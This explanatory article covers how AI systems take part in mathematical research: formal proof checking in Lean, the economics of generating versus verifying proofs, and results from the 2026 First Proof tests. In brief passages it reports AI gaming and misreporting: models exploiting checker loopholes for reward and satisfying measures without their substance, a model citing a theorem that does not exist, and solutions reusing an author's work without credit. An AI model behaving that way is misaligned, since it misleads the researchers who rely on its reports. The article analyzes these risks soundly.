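# Automating mathematical research with AI: which tasks suit it and how much output follows

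## What mathematical research consists of and how AI systems take part

In mathematical research, people look for new facts about numbers, shapes, equations and other abstract objects, and try to prove them. A statement that has been proved is called a theorem, and one that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved is called a conjecture. AI systems have become part of this work only recently. Most are built on large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to produce more of it. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, says these systems became generally useful in 2025.

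Proving theorems is the part of the job that outsiders know about, but a research project can involve any of these tasks, in almost any order:

- Choosing a problem: in 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart.
- Forming a conjecture: around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is larger than 2.
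- Searching the literature: an author who needs a fact about sums over prime numbers finds that Franz Mertens proved it in 1874.
- Finding examples and counterexamples: in May 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements of points that beat the square grid, long thought to be the best answer to Erdős's question, as Panidapu recounts in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*.
- Proving: Andrew Wiles published a proof of Fermat's claim in 1995, in 129 pages.
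- Checking: two months into the review of Wiles's first version, in 1993, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took a year to repair, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*.
- Formalizing, which means translating mathematics into code that a program can check: in February 2026 an AI agent from the company Math Inc. wrote 200,000 lines of such code for Maryna Viazovska's theorems on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions.
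- Writing up: the author spends two pages on the one new idea and a line on each routine step.
- Refereeing: an expert reads a paper for a journal, usually unpaid, and judges whether it is right, new and worth printing.
- Building definitions and theories: before Grigori Perelman could prove the Poincaré conjecture, William Thurston had to develop a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton a new way of describing how they change.

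The Poincaré example comes from Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, a test of AI systems that eleven mathematicians designed around questions from their own unpublished work. They argue that most of the important parts of modern research consist of working out the question and building a framework for answering it. Their test covers only the search for a proof once the question and framework are fixed, which they call the most measurable stage of research. Much of the evidence about AI in mathematics also concentrates on proofs, because one can mark a proof right or wrong and there is no comparable way to mark a definition.

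Until now, mathematicians have had to do nearly all of this alone or with one or two co-authors. The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math* reports Tao's view that AI and machine checking could let people specialize, as they do in the natural sciences, with software filling the gaps in a team's skills. How much the software does already varies widely. Quanta Magazine describes some projects in which a program forms a conjecture, proves it and verifies the proof with hardly any human help, and others in which a mathematician reaches the result through long conversations with a chatbot.

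### Proofs in words and proofs in code

A proof is a chain of statements that ends in the theorem. Each statement must follow from definitions, axioms (assumptions mathematicians accept at the outset) or statements already proved. For instance, to show that the sum of two even numbers is even, we can write the numbers as 2a and 2b, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2a + 2b, which equals 2(a + b). That is twice a whole number, so it is even.

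Almost all published proofs mix ordinary language and symbols as this one does, but they are far longer. Authors skip steps they expect a trained reader to fill in, and Panidapu points out that they sometimes assert a claim they feel sure of and leave the reader to verify it. This usually works, but a single false step can invalidate everything after it, whereas one slightly wrong measurement in a large data set does little harm. Checking a long proof therefore means reconstructing the missing steps, which can take experts months for a hard result.

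A formal proof leaves nothing to the reader. Its author writes it in a language so precise that a program can check every step, however trivial. Mathematicians call the translation into such a language formalization, and the software that supports it a proof assistant. The one they use most is Lean, which is both a programming language and a checker. In Lean, the arithmetic behind the example above takes two lines:

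```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : Nat) : 2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * (a + b) := by
  rw [Nat.mul_add]
```

The first line names the theorem and states that the two sides are equal for any natural numbers a and b. The second line proves it by rewriting the goal using `Nat.mul_add`, a rule in Lean's library for multiplying out brackets. Both sides are then identical, which completes the proof.

Commands such as `rw` are called tactics. A tactic is a small program that constructs a piece of the proof. Lean assembles these pieces into a proof term, a complete record of the argument in its basic logical language. A small core program called the kernel then checks that every step obeys the rules of the logic and that the term proves exactly the theorem in the first line. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel does nothing else, so a faulty tactic cannot make a false theorem pass; at worst it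 produces a term that the kernel rejects. The kernel applies the same checks whether the second line was written by a professor, a student or a language model that guessed a thousand times.

This design reduces what a user has to trust. In *Type Checking in Lean 4*, ammkrn explains that users can ignore possible bugs in the search for a proof and rely on a relatively small checker. That checker can also have bugs. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that Lean's developers strongly recommend also running important proofs through several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a mistake.

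Most formal proofs in Lean build on Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that its community writes and reviews, rather than starting from the axioms. By Mathlib's own statistics, it holds more than 107,000 definitions and 220,000 theorems from at least 588 contributors. In the Lean kernel arena's *Test "mathlib"*, a public comparison of checkers, the fastest rechecked the whole library in 63 seconds. Writing formal proofs has been much slower. Panidapu estimates that one proof takes anything from a few weeks to more than a year of human effort, and if Mathlib lacks the definitions a topic needs, those have to be written first. This has led to interest in autoformalization, where an AI system translates informal mathematics into formal language.

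The kernel checks only whether a proof establishes its formal statement. Lean cannot determine whether that statement is the theorem the author had in mind, here called statement match, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* states explicitly. Small details can cause a mismatch. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a formula copied symbol for symbol from a paper may mean something else in code. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-authored by Tao, adds that a checked proof can be correct and faithful to its source but still not be a contribution, because the result was already known or nobody has a use for it.

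### How a model works on a problem

Most of the recent results come from reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before giving an answer. Given an open problem, such a model writes down an approach, tries it on small cases, and goes back to try another when it runs into an obstacle, sometimes over the equivalent of many pages. The final output is written as a proof, but it may well be wrong.

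The simplest way to get more out of the model is to run it again on the same problem, which gives a different attempt. This works only if a person or a program can tell the good attempts from the bad, and tools help with that. A model with web search can look for earlier results, and one that can run code can test a claim numerically before trying to prove it. A model connected to Lean can propose a tactic, read the resulting error message or remaining goal, and propose another. Anthropic reports that its Claude models often formalize a new result while still working on it, and appear to use the partial formal proofs to check their approach.

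For larger jobs, developers write a harness, which is software that calls one or more models many times, assigns them roles and combines their answers. An agent is a running copy of a model with its own task and tools. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, compares a system of such agents to a research team. In the set-up Pagel describes, a human mathematician frames the question and steers the agents, which split the problem into smaller claims and try to prove each one, with many attempts running in parallel. Some agents supervise the others, comparing progress and dropping dead ends.

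The basic unit of cost is the token, a word or a fragment of a word. Companies charge for the tokens a model reads and writes, so longer working, a second attempt or an extra agent adds to the cost. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) reports that computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem in the second round of the First Proof test, which used models available to the public in May 2026. The formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem used about six billion output tokens. Neither figure includes the hours people spent choosing the problem, steering the system or reading its output. The cost of one success is also hard to interpret without the cost of the failures, and Tao warns that much of the public evidence omits the number of attempts, the help people gave and the computing used, and that successes get announced while failures do not.

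### Generation, verification and digestion

A proof on a screen is not yet a piece of mathematics that others can use. Tao sorted out what lies in between in *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, a talk at Stanford in May 2026 that divided the solving of a problem into three stages:

1. Proof generation is finding a complete argument.
2. Proof verification is making sure that the argument contains no errors.
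3. Proof digestion is understanding the main ideas, how they connect to earlier work, how somebody might have thought of them, and which further questions they open up.

When people did all three stages, the stages took roughly equal effort and tended to happen together. Someone who had spent months finding a proof had usually checked and understood most of it along the way, so counting only the first stage did little harm. AI has greatly sped up generation and verification, but Tao said in May that digestion had not become any faster. He tests for digestion by asking whether anybody can give a talk on the proof and take questions from the audience. He calls a proof that fails this test only "two-thirds of a proof". One of his examples is a correct ten-page proof by a GPT model that reproves Mertens's theorem at length without naming it, so a reader would mistake a textbook fact for one of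 the core ideas.

By August, Tao had expanded the scheme to five stages. The later essay lists a clear write-up after verification, then acceptance by other mathematicians, then the slow absorption of the result into textbooks and standard theory. Three stages are mostly enough for interpreting the numbers that companies and researchers publish.

Throughput is the number of results that pass a stated stage per unit of time, and yield is the share of attempted problems on which a run produces a correct result. Suppose a system attempts 1,000 problems in a month and returns 300 purported proofs, of which 100 are correct. Its yield is 10 percent. Suppose also that experts have time to read 60 of the purported proofs that month and find 20 correct ones, three of which end up in a seminar talk. The system's monthly throughput is then 300 results generated, 20 verified or three digested, so a figure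 for "results per month" is ambiguous unless it names the stage. The yield can't be known until someone has checked all 300 purported proofs, and the 200 wrong ones take up experts' time just as the correct ones do.

On the website that collects Erdős's problems, Tao counted about 20 AI-assisted solutions in May whose posters said they had no time to check or explain them. These solutions are known only to have been generated. In September, Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reported that mathematicians had begun to use a Lean proof as a time-stamp, claiming a theorem before writing it up in a form people can follow. One of them, Tristan Buckmaster, held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it.

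As of December 2026, AI systems can both generate and verify proofs for some of the hardest problems in mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers, that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had produced with Claude (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Claude agents have also formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, and in October OpenAI released hundreds of results, most of them from a single prompt, as Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Digestion, the work of understanding these results, is far behind. Pagel writes that no human has read the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof. Few people, if any, fully understand the arguments behind OpenAI's results, just under half of which came with Lean proofs.

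## Why cheap attempts and cheap checking make a task suitable

AI systems have sped up finding and checking proofs far more than understanding them. A common explanation is that a model can attempt a proof many times using few resources, and a program can then pick out the attempts that worked. If this is right, other parts of mathematical research should suit AI to the extent that they share these two features.

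### Checking a proof and finding one

Asymmetry of verification is the idea that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. Wei illustrates it in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* with a sudoku, which can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. The asymmetry varies a lot between tasks. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and a new diet takes a moment to propose but years to test.

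Formal proofs, like sudoku solutions, are much easier to check than to find. In *Quadratic type checking for objective type theory*, van den Berg and den Besten (2021) proved that checking takes at most quadratic time for one formal language in which a proof records every step of its computations. Doubling the length of a proof therefore roughly quadruples the checking time at worst. Finding a proof by brute force is hopeless, because an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁷⁰ possible strings of just 100 symbols.

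Cleverer searches do much better, but computer scientists don't know whether any method can quickly find a short proof whenever one exists. This is a version of the P versus NP problem, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Most experts think it can't, but nobody has proved this. Such a result would concern only the hardest cases, so a particular theorem may still have an easy proof, and a model that has learned from many earlier proofs may find it in a few guesses.

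The claim that checking a proof is fast relative to its length also needs qualifying. Kurt Gödel showed in 1936 that a formal system can prove certain statements only with enormously long proofs. In addition, Lean and most similar systems leave routine computations out of the recorded proof, so the checker has to redo them. Van den Berg and den Besten give a one-line proof that two enormous numbers are equal, which most checkers would not finish checking before the end of the universe. Such cases are rare in ordinary mathematics. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second checker for Lean that can verify all of Mathlib and runs only 20 to 50 percent slower than the original.

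None of this carries over automatically to proofs in ordinary language. A step that the author left to the reader may be as hard as the theorem itself. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, the number theorist Kontorovich (2025) argues that checking a frontier paper may not be much easier than writing it. Kontorovich imagines an AI system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. A mathematician would have to read all 100 to find the bad one, and might still miss it. Kontorovich would rather have a system that produces ten papers a year, each with a formal proof. The first system is probably more useful than this preference suggests, since a paper that is 99 percent likely to be right is an excellent lead, but nobody could safely build on its theorems without reading the paper.

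Some results written in words are easier to check than others. If the result is that a certain object exists, a program can often test the object directly. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that where such a quick and exact test exists, the main difficulty is generating candidates, and that elsewhere it is establishing that an idea is correct, new and worth pursuing. But even a counterexample can take a lot of checking. In *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), researchers used GPT-5.4 Pro to construct one for AdaBoost, a well-known machine-learning algorithm. The model's responses during verification alone took over 12 hours, and its critiques of the solution missed some errors. The researchers concluded that the collaboration had mostly shifted human effort from generating arguments to verifying them.

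People can also make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. Wei's examples are answer keys for competition problems and test cases for programs. Once someone has written a theorem's statement in Lean, the kernel can check any number of attempted proofs. Partial checks can be useful too. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research, recommends having the model test each formula by brute force on small cases. The test immediately catches mistakes that can look plausible, such as a missing factor of two, although passing it doesn't prove the formula.

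### What an automatic checker provides

An automatic checker is useful both when developers train a model and when people use it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts. A score is called a verifiable reward when it comes from an objective test, such as whether the answer matches a known one or whether Lean accepts the proof. With such rewards, people don't need to write out solutions or grade attempts, so training can use an enormous number of attempts.

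Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, lists three conditions for this kind of practice: the model can start afresh, it can make many attempts, and an automated process can reward each one. Wei goes further and proposes a "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei breaks verifiability down into five properties:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
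- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions as better or worse.

Proving a statement in Lean generally has the first four but lacks the fifth, because the kernel only accepts or rejects a proof. If every attempt at a problem fails, all of them get the same score and the model learns little from that problem. The "law" is more of a rule of thumb than a measured relationship. Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that models have so far solved them, but researchers tend to choose benchmarks that are easy to check.

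A system that generates candidates, checks them, keeps those that pass and retrains on them can still miss some correct results. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyzes a mathematical model of such a system and proves that the system eventually finds every result in a finite domain if it never forgets a result, each undiscovered result keeps a real chance of appearing, the checker accepts correct results often enough, and the checker never accepts a wrong one. Retraining can break the second condition. Repeatedly rewarding early discoveries can make the probability of the alternatives shrink exponentially, and some may never appear. Tying each new version to a fixed starting distribution prevents this, but the system still cannot find a result that had no chance of appearing under that distribution. Checker mistakes also do more harm in training than in use, because accepting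 a wrong result can teach the system to produce more like it.

When the system is in use, the same checker filters out failed proofs. *Eureka* (2026) reports on a system that tried to prove about 2,000 formal statements in Lean and failed on 116. The evaluation cost \$307, or about 15 cents per statement, and 42 percent of that went to failed attempts. Failures were far more expensive on a set of olympiad problems, where each solved problem, counting the failed attempts, cost 5.3 times as much as the run that solved it. The total was still only about \$1.18 per solved problem, because no person had to read the failed proofs. Simpler searches can cost even less. The method in *VERITAS* (2026) cost less than one cent per theorem attempted on a benchmark of 244.

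### What one true result costs

A failed attempt at a proof does little damage because it leaves the problem as it was, whereas a failed drug trial may harm patients and a failed bridge may kill people. *AI for Mathematics* (2026), a survey, argues that even a model whose ideas are rarely correct can make research more efficient if checking is fast enough. It calls this "verification leverage".

Suppose a model attempts *N* problems, and let

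- *a* be the cost of an attempt,
- *y* be the yield, the share of problems it solves correctly,
- *s* be the share of its correct answers that it flags as solved,
- *f* be the false-positive rate, the share of its wrong answers that it also flags as solved, and
- *c* be the cost of checking one flagged answer.

The model then flags *N·y·s* correct answers and *N·(1 − y)·f* wrong ones. The attempts cost *N·a* in total, and an expert has to check every flagged answer at a cost of *c* each. If the expert always judges correctly, dividing the total cost by the number of correct flagged answers gives

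cost per true result = *a* / (*y·s*) + *c* · [1 + (1 − *y*)·*f* / (*y·s*)]

The first term is the cost of the attempts, including failures, and the second is the cost of checking, including time spent on wrong answers.

In an invented example, a model attempts 1,000 problems and solves 100. It flags 80 of these as solved, along with 90 of its 900 wrong answers. An expert needs two days to check each of the 170 flagged answers, so checking takes 340 days, or 4.25 days per correct result. Now suppose the model gives the same 80 results as formal proofs, and the formal checker accepts no wrong proofs. The expert only has to read each statement to confirm it is the intended one, which takes half a day per result, or 40 days in total. The table also shows the results for harder problems, where the yield falls to 1 percent.

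| Illustrative case | True results | Wrong answers flagged | Expert days | Days per true result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield 10%, proofs in words | 80 | 90 | 340 | 4.25 |
| Yield 10%, formal proofs | 80 | 0 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Yield 1%, proofs in words | 8 | 99 | 214 | 26.75 |
| Yield 1%, formal proofs | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |

A lower yield raises the computing bill and, without a formal checker, also means that an expert spends more time checking wrong answers. If a mathematician could solve one of these problems unaided in ten days, the model would be well worth using at a yield of 10 percent and a waste of time at 1 percent, unless its proofs were formal. Adoption could therefore look sudden as yields improve. In *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) use the term "capability threshold" for the point at which a model's performance and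 the available checks together make the model reliable enough for routine use on a task.

Avestimehr and colleagues call the problem of rising false positives the contamination trap. As a system uses up the easy results, correct new ones become rarer among its candidates, and a false-positive rate that used to be harmless becomes too high. In the example above, keeping wrong answers to a tenth of everything flagged would require a false-positive rate of about 1 percent at the higher yield and 0.09 percent at the lower one. Each new result also takes more attempts because the system keeps finding the same things. In their model, if the chance of hitting the *j*th easiest result is proportional to *j*^−α, with α greater than 1, then finding *D* different results takes roughly *D*^α attempts. With α = 2, ten times as many results take a hundred times as many attempts.

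When checking an attempt costs much more than generating it, cheaper generation hardly helps. If a check costs 100 times as much as an attempt and every attempt needs one, making attempts free would increase the results from a fixed budget by only 1 percent. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that this imbalance will grow across the economy, as computing makes work cheaper to automate and the scarcity of experts makes it more expensive to verify. It also predicts that many users will respond by skipping verification.

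An AI checker for proofs in words can close part of the gap, and it is cheap to run. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a method that splits a proof into blocks and checks each one. On a set of 200 proofs, it cost about 17 cents per run, against 2 cents for simply asking the model for a grade. The share of wrong proofs that get through matters more than the price. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compares three methods on solutions to university competition problems, each allowed to reject at most 5 percent of the correct ones. Voting among many verdicts on the whole proof let through 59 percent of the wrong proofs. Searching for errors step by step let through 14 percent, and adding a specially trained model to confirm the errors reduced this to 5 percent. If 10 percent of the proofs were correct and each expert check took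 two days, experts would spend about 13, 4.6 and 3 days per true result with the three methods. Research proofs are longer and less familiar, so the rates may well be worse for them.

In one encouraging case from research, for *Lower Bounds for Advection-Diffusion Equations* (2026), a system called QED produced 66 candidate proofs. Its own AI verifier accepted 14, and an expert confirmed all 14, although it is unclear how many of the 52 rejected candidates were correct. The AI work cost about \$600, or \$43 per accepted proof. Other systems cost more. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports spending over \$200 per attempted research problem, mostly because its system repeatedly calls top models to write and check proofs. At the success rate in the first row of the table, such a system would cost \$2,500 per true result for computing alone, which is substantial but probably comparable to the cost of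 four days of an expert's time.

### Which tasks should suit AI best

These arguments give a rough ranking of the tasks in mathematical research. A task should suit AI better if checking a result is easy and reliable, if an attempt takes little effort, and if the goal is clear enough that everyone would recognize success. The rankings below are predictions, and the order of neighboring rows is debatable.

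| Task | How people or programs check a result | Cost of an attempt | Clarity of the goal | Predicted suitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding examples and counterexamples that a program can score | Program, often in seconds | Low | Very high | Very high |
| Proving a statement already written in Lean | Kernel, usually in seconds or minutes | Cents to dollars on benchmarks, more for research | Very high | Very high |
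| Formalizing a known proof | Kernel for the proof, a person for the statement | Moderate to high | High | High |
| Searching the literature | A person reads the source; a failed search proves little | Low | High for a specific fact | High |
| Proving a theorem in words | Experts, over days or months | Up to hundreds of dollars | High | Medium |
| Checking or refereeing a proof in words | An error is easy to confirm, the absence of errors is not | Low | High for correctness, lower for importance | Medium |
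| Forming conjectures | Tests on small cases can refute but not prove | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Writing up | Readers, with some disagreement | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Choosing problems | Later research, over years | Low | Low | Low |
| Building definitions and theories | Later research, over years or decades | High | Low | Low |

The ranking would be wrong if, for example, models came up with definitions that mathematicians widely adopted but still struggled to find examples that a program can score. It would also be in doubt if formal proofs needed as much expert time per result as proofs written in words.

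### Objections

A checkable result isn't necessarily valuable, since a program could prove any number of true statements that nobody wants to know. Tao relates this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For a long time, solving open problems went along with new techniques, trained students and better theories, so mathematicians could use the number of solutions as a rough measure of overall progress. Tao expects AI to break this link, partly because generative models are unusually good at scoring well on a measure without achieving what it stands for, and partly because companies profit from achievements they can count.

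The objection is right, but it concerns the value of the output rather than which tasks models can do. Mathematicians already largely know the value of solving a problem they have cared about for decades. If a system chooses its own problems, someone has to judge the results, and we can include the time that takes. Suppose an expert needs half a day to read a formal statement and another half to decide whether it is interesting, and one result in ten is worth keeping. Each worthwhile result then takes ten days of expert time, even though no human needs to check the proofs.

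A system can also satisfy a checker without producing the intended result if the formal statement is the wrong one or the checker has a bug. Carneiro reports that Lean's kernel had a clean record in version 3, but that extending it for version 4 introduced errors serious enough to threaten the soundness of the logic. Training makes this problem worse, since the model can learn to use any loophole that earns a reward. In the formula, a formal checker's false-positive rate is very low but not zero, and the checking cost includes reading the statement. Extra safeguards are affordable, at least on benchmarks. The system in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) uses an AI reviewer as well as Lean. It proved all 672 problems in a benchmark based on a university competition at an average cost of \$4.72, including \$1.20 for the reviewer.

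The most serious limitation is that no checker exists for choosing problems or building theories. Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that the core of research is recognizing which questions matter and which structures are meaningful. Tao considers theory-building at least as significant as problem solving and says that it needs its own analysis. Programs can, for instance, test a conjecture on small cases or confirm that a new definition implies the theorems it should, but they can't determine whether the definition will still be useful in twenty years. The argument from easy checking therefore gives no reason to expect rapid progress in these areas, and neither does success on fixed problems.

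However, models also improve on tasks that have no automatic checker. Kontorovich notes that about half of the AI systems that claimed gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad worked entirely in natural language. *AI for Mathematics* describes Aletheia, a research agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in natural language and has produced publishable results. In the second round of the First Proof test, expert referees passed at least one AI solution for seven of the ten problems. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) lists the individual verdicts.

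These results show that AI can make progress without an automatic checker, but they are consistent with progress coming sooner and costing less per result with one. Karpathy suggests that on unverifiable tasks, models have to rely on imitation or on skills that generalize from other tasks. Such skills may carry over well to writing proofs in words, which uses much the same reasoning as solving problems with known answers, and those problems are easy to train on. Choosing a good problem or definition may use that reasoning much less. If the skills carry over even to those choices, progress on the tasks in the lower rows of the table could catch up quickly, though people would still have to spend time deciding which results to keep.

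## Controlled tests on unpublished research problems

The cost of a correct result depends on a system's yield and false-positive rate, which companies rarely report in their announcements. The announcements also leave unclear how much people helped and whether the model had seen much of the solution during training.

First Proof tries to control for all of this. Its problems come from unpublished work, so a model cannot find the answers online. The project ran three batches of ten problems in 2026 and changed the rules considerably along the way.

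| | Batch 1 (February) | Batch 2 (June) | Batch 3 (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the human proofs | About 5 pages or less | At most 8 pages | At most 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Anyone | The organizers | The organizers |
| Systems tested | Open to all | 4 | 5 |
| Time allowed | One week | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Grading | Informal online discussion | One of four verdicts per solution | Separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution |

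### From an open experiment to a blind test

In February, the organizers posted the first ten questions, kept the answers encrypted and invited anyone to try them. Most were lemmas, intermediate results used to prove a larger theorem. Abouzaid and colleagues had already given GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think one try at many of the questions, and the models struggled. Scientific American reported that companies' internal systems then did far better than their public models.

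It is hard to know how much credit those systems deserve. OpenAI said it used "limited human supervision" and sometimes suggested retrying strategies that looked promising. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* points out that the project's rules forbade such help. According to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*, some of the solutions were nearly impossible to vet. The first batch had no formal grading and no reliable record of human input, so it doesn't give a usable count of the problems any system solved on its own.

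For the second batch, the organizers ran every system themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* describes the procedure:

1. Mathematicians submitted problems with proofs of at most eight pages and stated in advance how novel and difficult they considered each proof. They agreed not to discuss the problems with any AI system that would retain the data.
2. The organizers had the contributors try each problem on several models, with a limit of 30 minutes. They dropped two problems that followed quickly from published results. The models solved none of the ten that remained.
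3. The organizers installed each entrant's software on a fresh cloud server, gave it the ten problems and collected its solutions within 24 hours. Nobody could interact with it in the meantime.
4. Two or three experts reviewed each solution, knowing the system only by an animal name such as Ocelot or Badger.
5. The editors turned the reviews into a single verdict: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject.

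A solution passed if it received either of the top two verdicts. To separate minor from major revisions, reviewers asked themselves whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix the gap without anyone checking the fix.

Nature called this the first test in which mathematicians formally graded AI answers to research-level problems absent from the training data. Only publicly available models could take part, which excluded Google's Aletheia, so the results don't show what the companies' best internal systems could do. The preliminary screening probably made the problems a little harder for AI than a random sample of research lemmas.

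### What the second batch found

| System | Main model | Passed | Essentially flawless | Computing cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 2 | \$3,186 | \$531 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | \$4,799 | \$960 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, called directly | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 2 | \$117 | \$23 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | \$1,014 | \$1,014 |

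The number of problems each system solved depends heavily on the grading rule. If only essentially flawless solutions count, the best systems solved two. ProofCouncil's total is also sometimes given as seven, because errors in OpenAI's service prevented it from producing anything for Problem 6. The organizers thought its solution would plausibly have been essentially flawless, since ProofCouncil did at least as well as GPT-5.5 Pro on every other problem. Momus also had technical faults, so its single pass may understate what it can do.

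A solution could pass without being acceptable to a journal, because the organizers told reviewers to rate any correct and comprehensible proof at minor revisions or better, however bad its writing or citations. This mattered for Problem 2, which Richard Schwartz had adapted from a theorem about paper Möbius bands that he published in 2025. Three systems solved it by translating his proof into the new setting, and two of them reused his labels for points and lines without citing the paper. The organizers wrote that a human author who did this would have been flagged for plagiarism.

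Some of the successes were more original. ProofCouncil solved Problem 5, on equations with random noise, with a proof that differed from the human one and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result. Three specialists had taken four to five weeks to find the human proof. All three reviewers rated ProofCouncil's proof essentially flawless.

The time people spent on a problem poorly predicted whether the systems could solve it. Two mathematicians put several months of serious effort into the work behind Problem 6, and GPT-5.5 Pro solved the problem for \$11. Larry Guth estimated that Problem 4 had taken him about two weeks, at a third of his working time, but no system solved it. GPT-5.5 Pro's attempt quoted essentially the statement to be proved as a theorem from one of Guth's earlier papers, but that paper contains no such theorem.

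*最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026) reports that Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, suggested the unsolved problems were further from the published literature rather than harder. Schwartz's problem fits this explanation well. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team said that on some problems the systems never found the one clever idea the human proof relied on, and on others they had the right approach but could not complete the details.

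### The third batch

In October, the organizers tested five systems on problems with proofs of up to 12 pages. About thirty reviewers met for two days to grade the anonymous solutions. They rated correctness on a scale from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if its average score was at least 0.5.

Negative marks are meant to discourage guessing. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and no answer 0. Submitting a proof then raises a system's expected score only if the proof is more likely to be right than wrong. Scoring with penalties is closer to real research than scoring without them, because a wrong proof uses up the time of the expert who checks it.

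| System | Models used | Solutions submitted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and Astra Pro, with Claude and Gemini models | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, called directly | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 10 | 0 |

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for MerLean and Siege, which it takes from the official report. Only Siege used the option to leave problems blank. Three of its five submissions were correct, a slightly lower share than that of Astra, which answered every problem. Siege may still have spared the reviewers several wrong proofs, but nobody can tell without seeing what it withheld.

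Humanize was the only system in the test built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. All ten of its submissions contained major errors, and the run cost about \$2,000. In its press release, First Proof (2026) reports that reviewers found the system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. The result suggests that a large computing budget cannot make up for a weaker model. However, Humanize also used its own harness, the software around the model, so the test can't separate the effects of the two. The organizers plan to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to find out how they fail.

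The solutions scored much lower on attribution and exposition than on correctness. Reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition. Models cite the literature substantially better than they did in June, but a mathematician who wanted to publish one of these proofs would often still have to trace the sources and rewrite the text.

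### What the extra computing buys

Astra's run on all ten problems cost \$36, or about \$5 per correct answer. ProofCouncil's run cost \$1,888, or about \$210 per correct answer. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than Astra for an extra \$1,852, or \$926 per additional correct answer.

ProofCouncil spends this money on more attempts and more checking. In the June version, a panel of models from three companies reviewed and improved GPT-5.5 Pro's answers. ProofCouncil spent between \$36 and \$86 on each of the four problems that GPT-5.5 Pro could also solve alone. The two further problems it solved cost \$1,025 together. The three it failed cost \$1,945, most of the total, as one would expect of a system that keeps trying when a problem is hard.

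At first sight the harness looks like a bad deal, since \$926 is about 180 times what Astra costs per correct answer. But these figures leave out the reviewers. To obtain one correct proof, an expert has to read an average of 1.43 solutions from Astra and 1.11 from ProofCouncil. If checking one solution costs *c* dollars, then

- Astra costs 5 + 1.43*c* per correct proof, and
- ProofCouncil costs 210 + 1.11*c*.

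The two are equal when *c* is about \$645. If a check costs more than that, ProofCouncil is cheaper overall. A careful check of a research proof can take an expert a day or two, so ProofCouncil may well be worth its higher price when someone has to verify every answer. For a mathematician who just wants ideas to try, Astra alone is better value.

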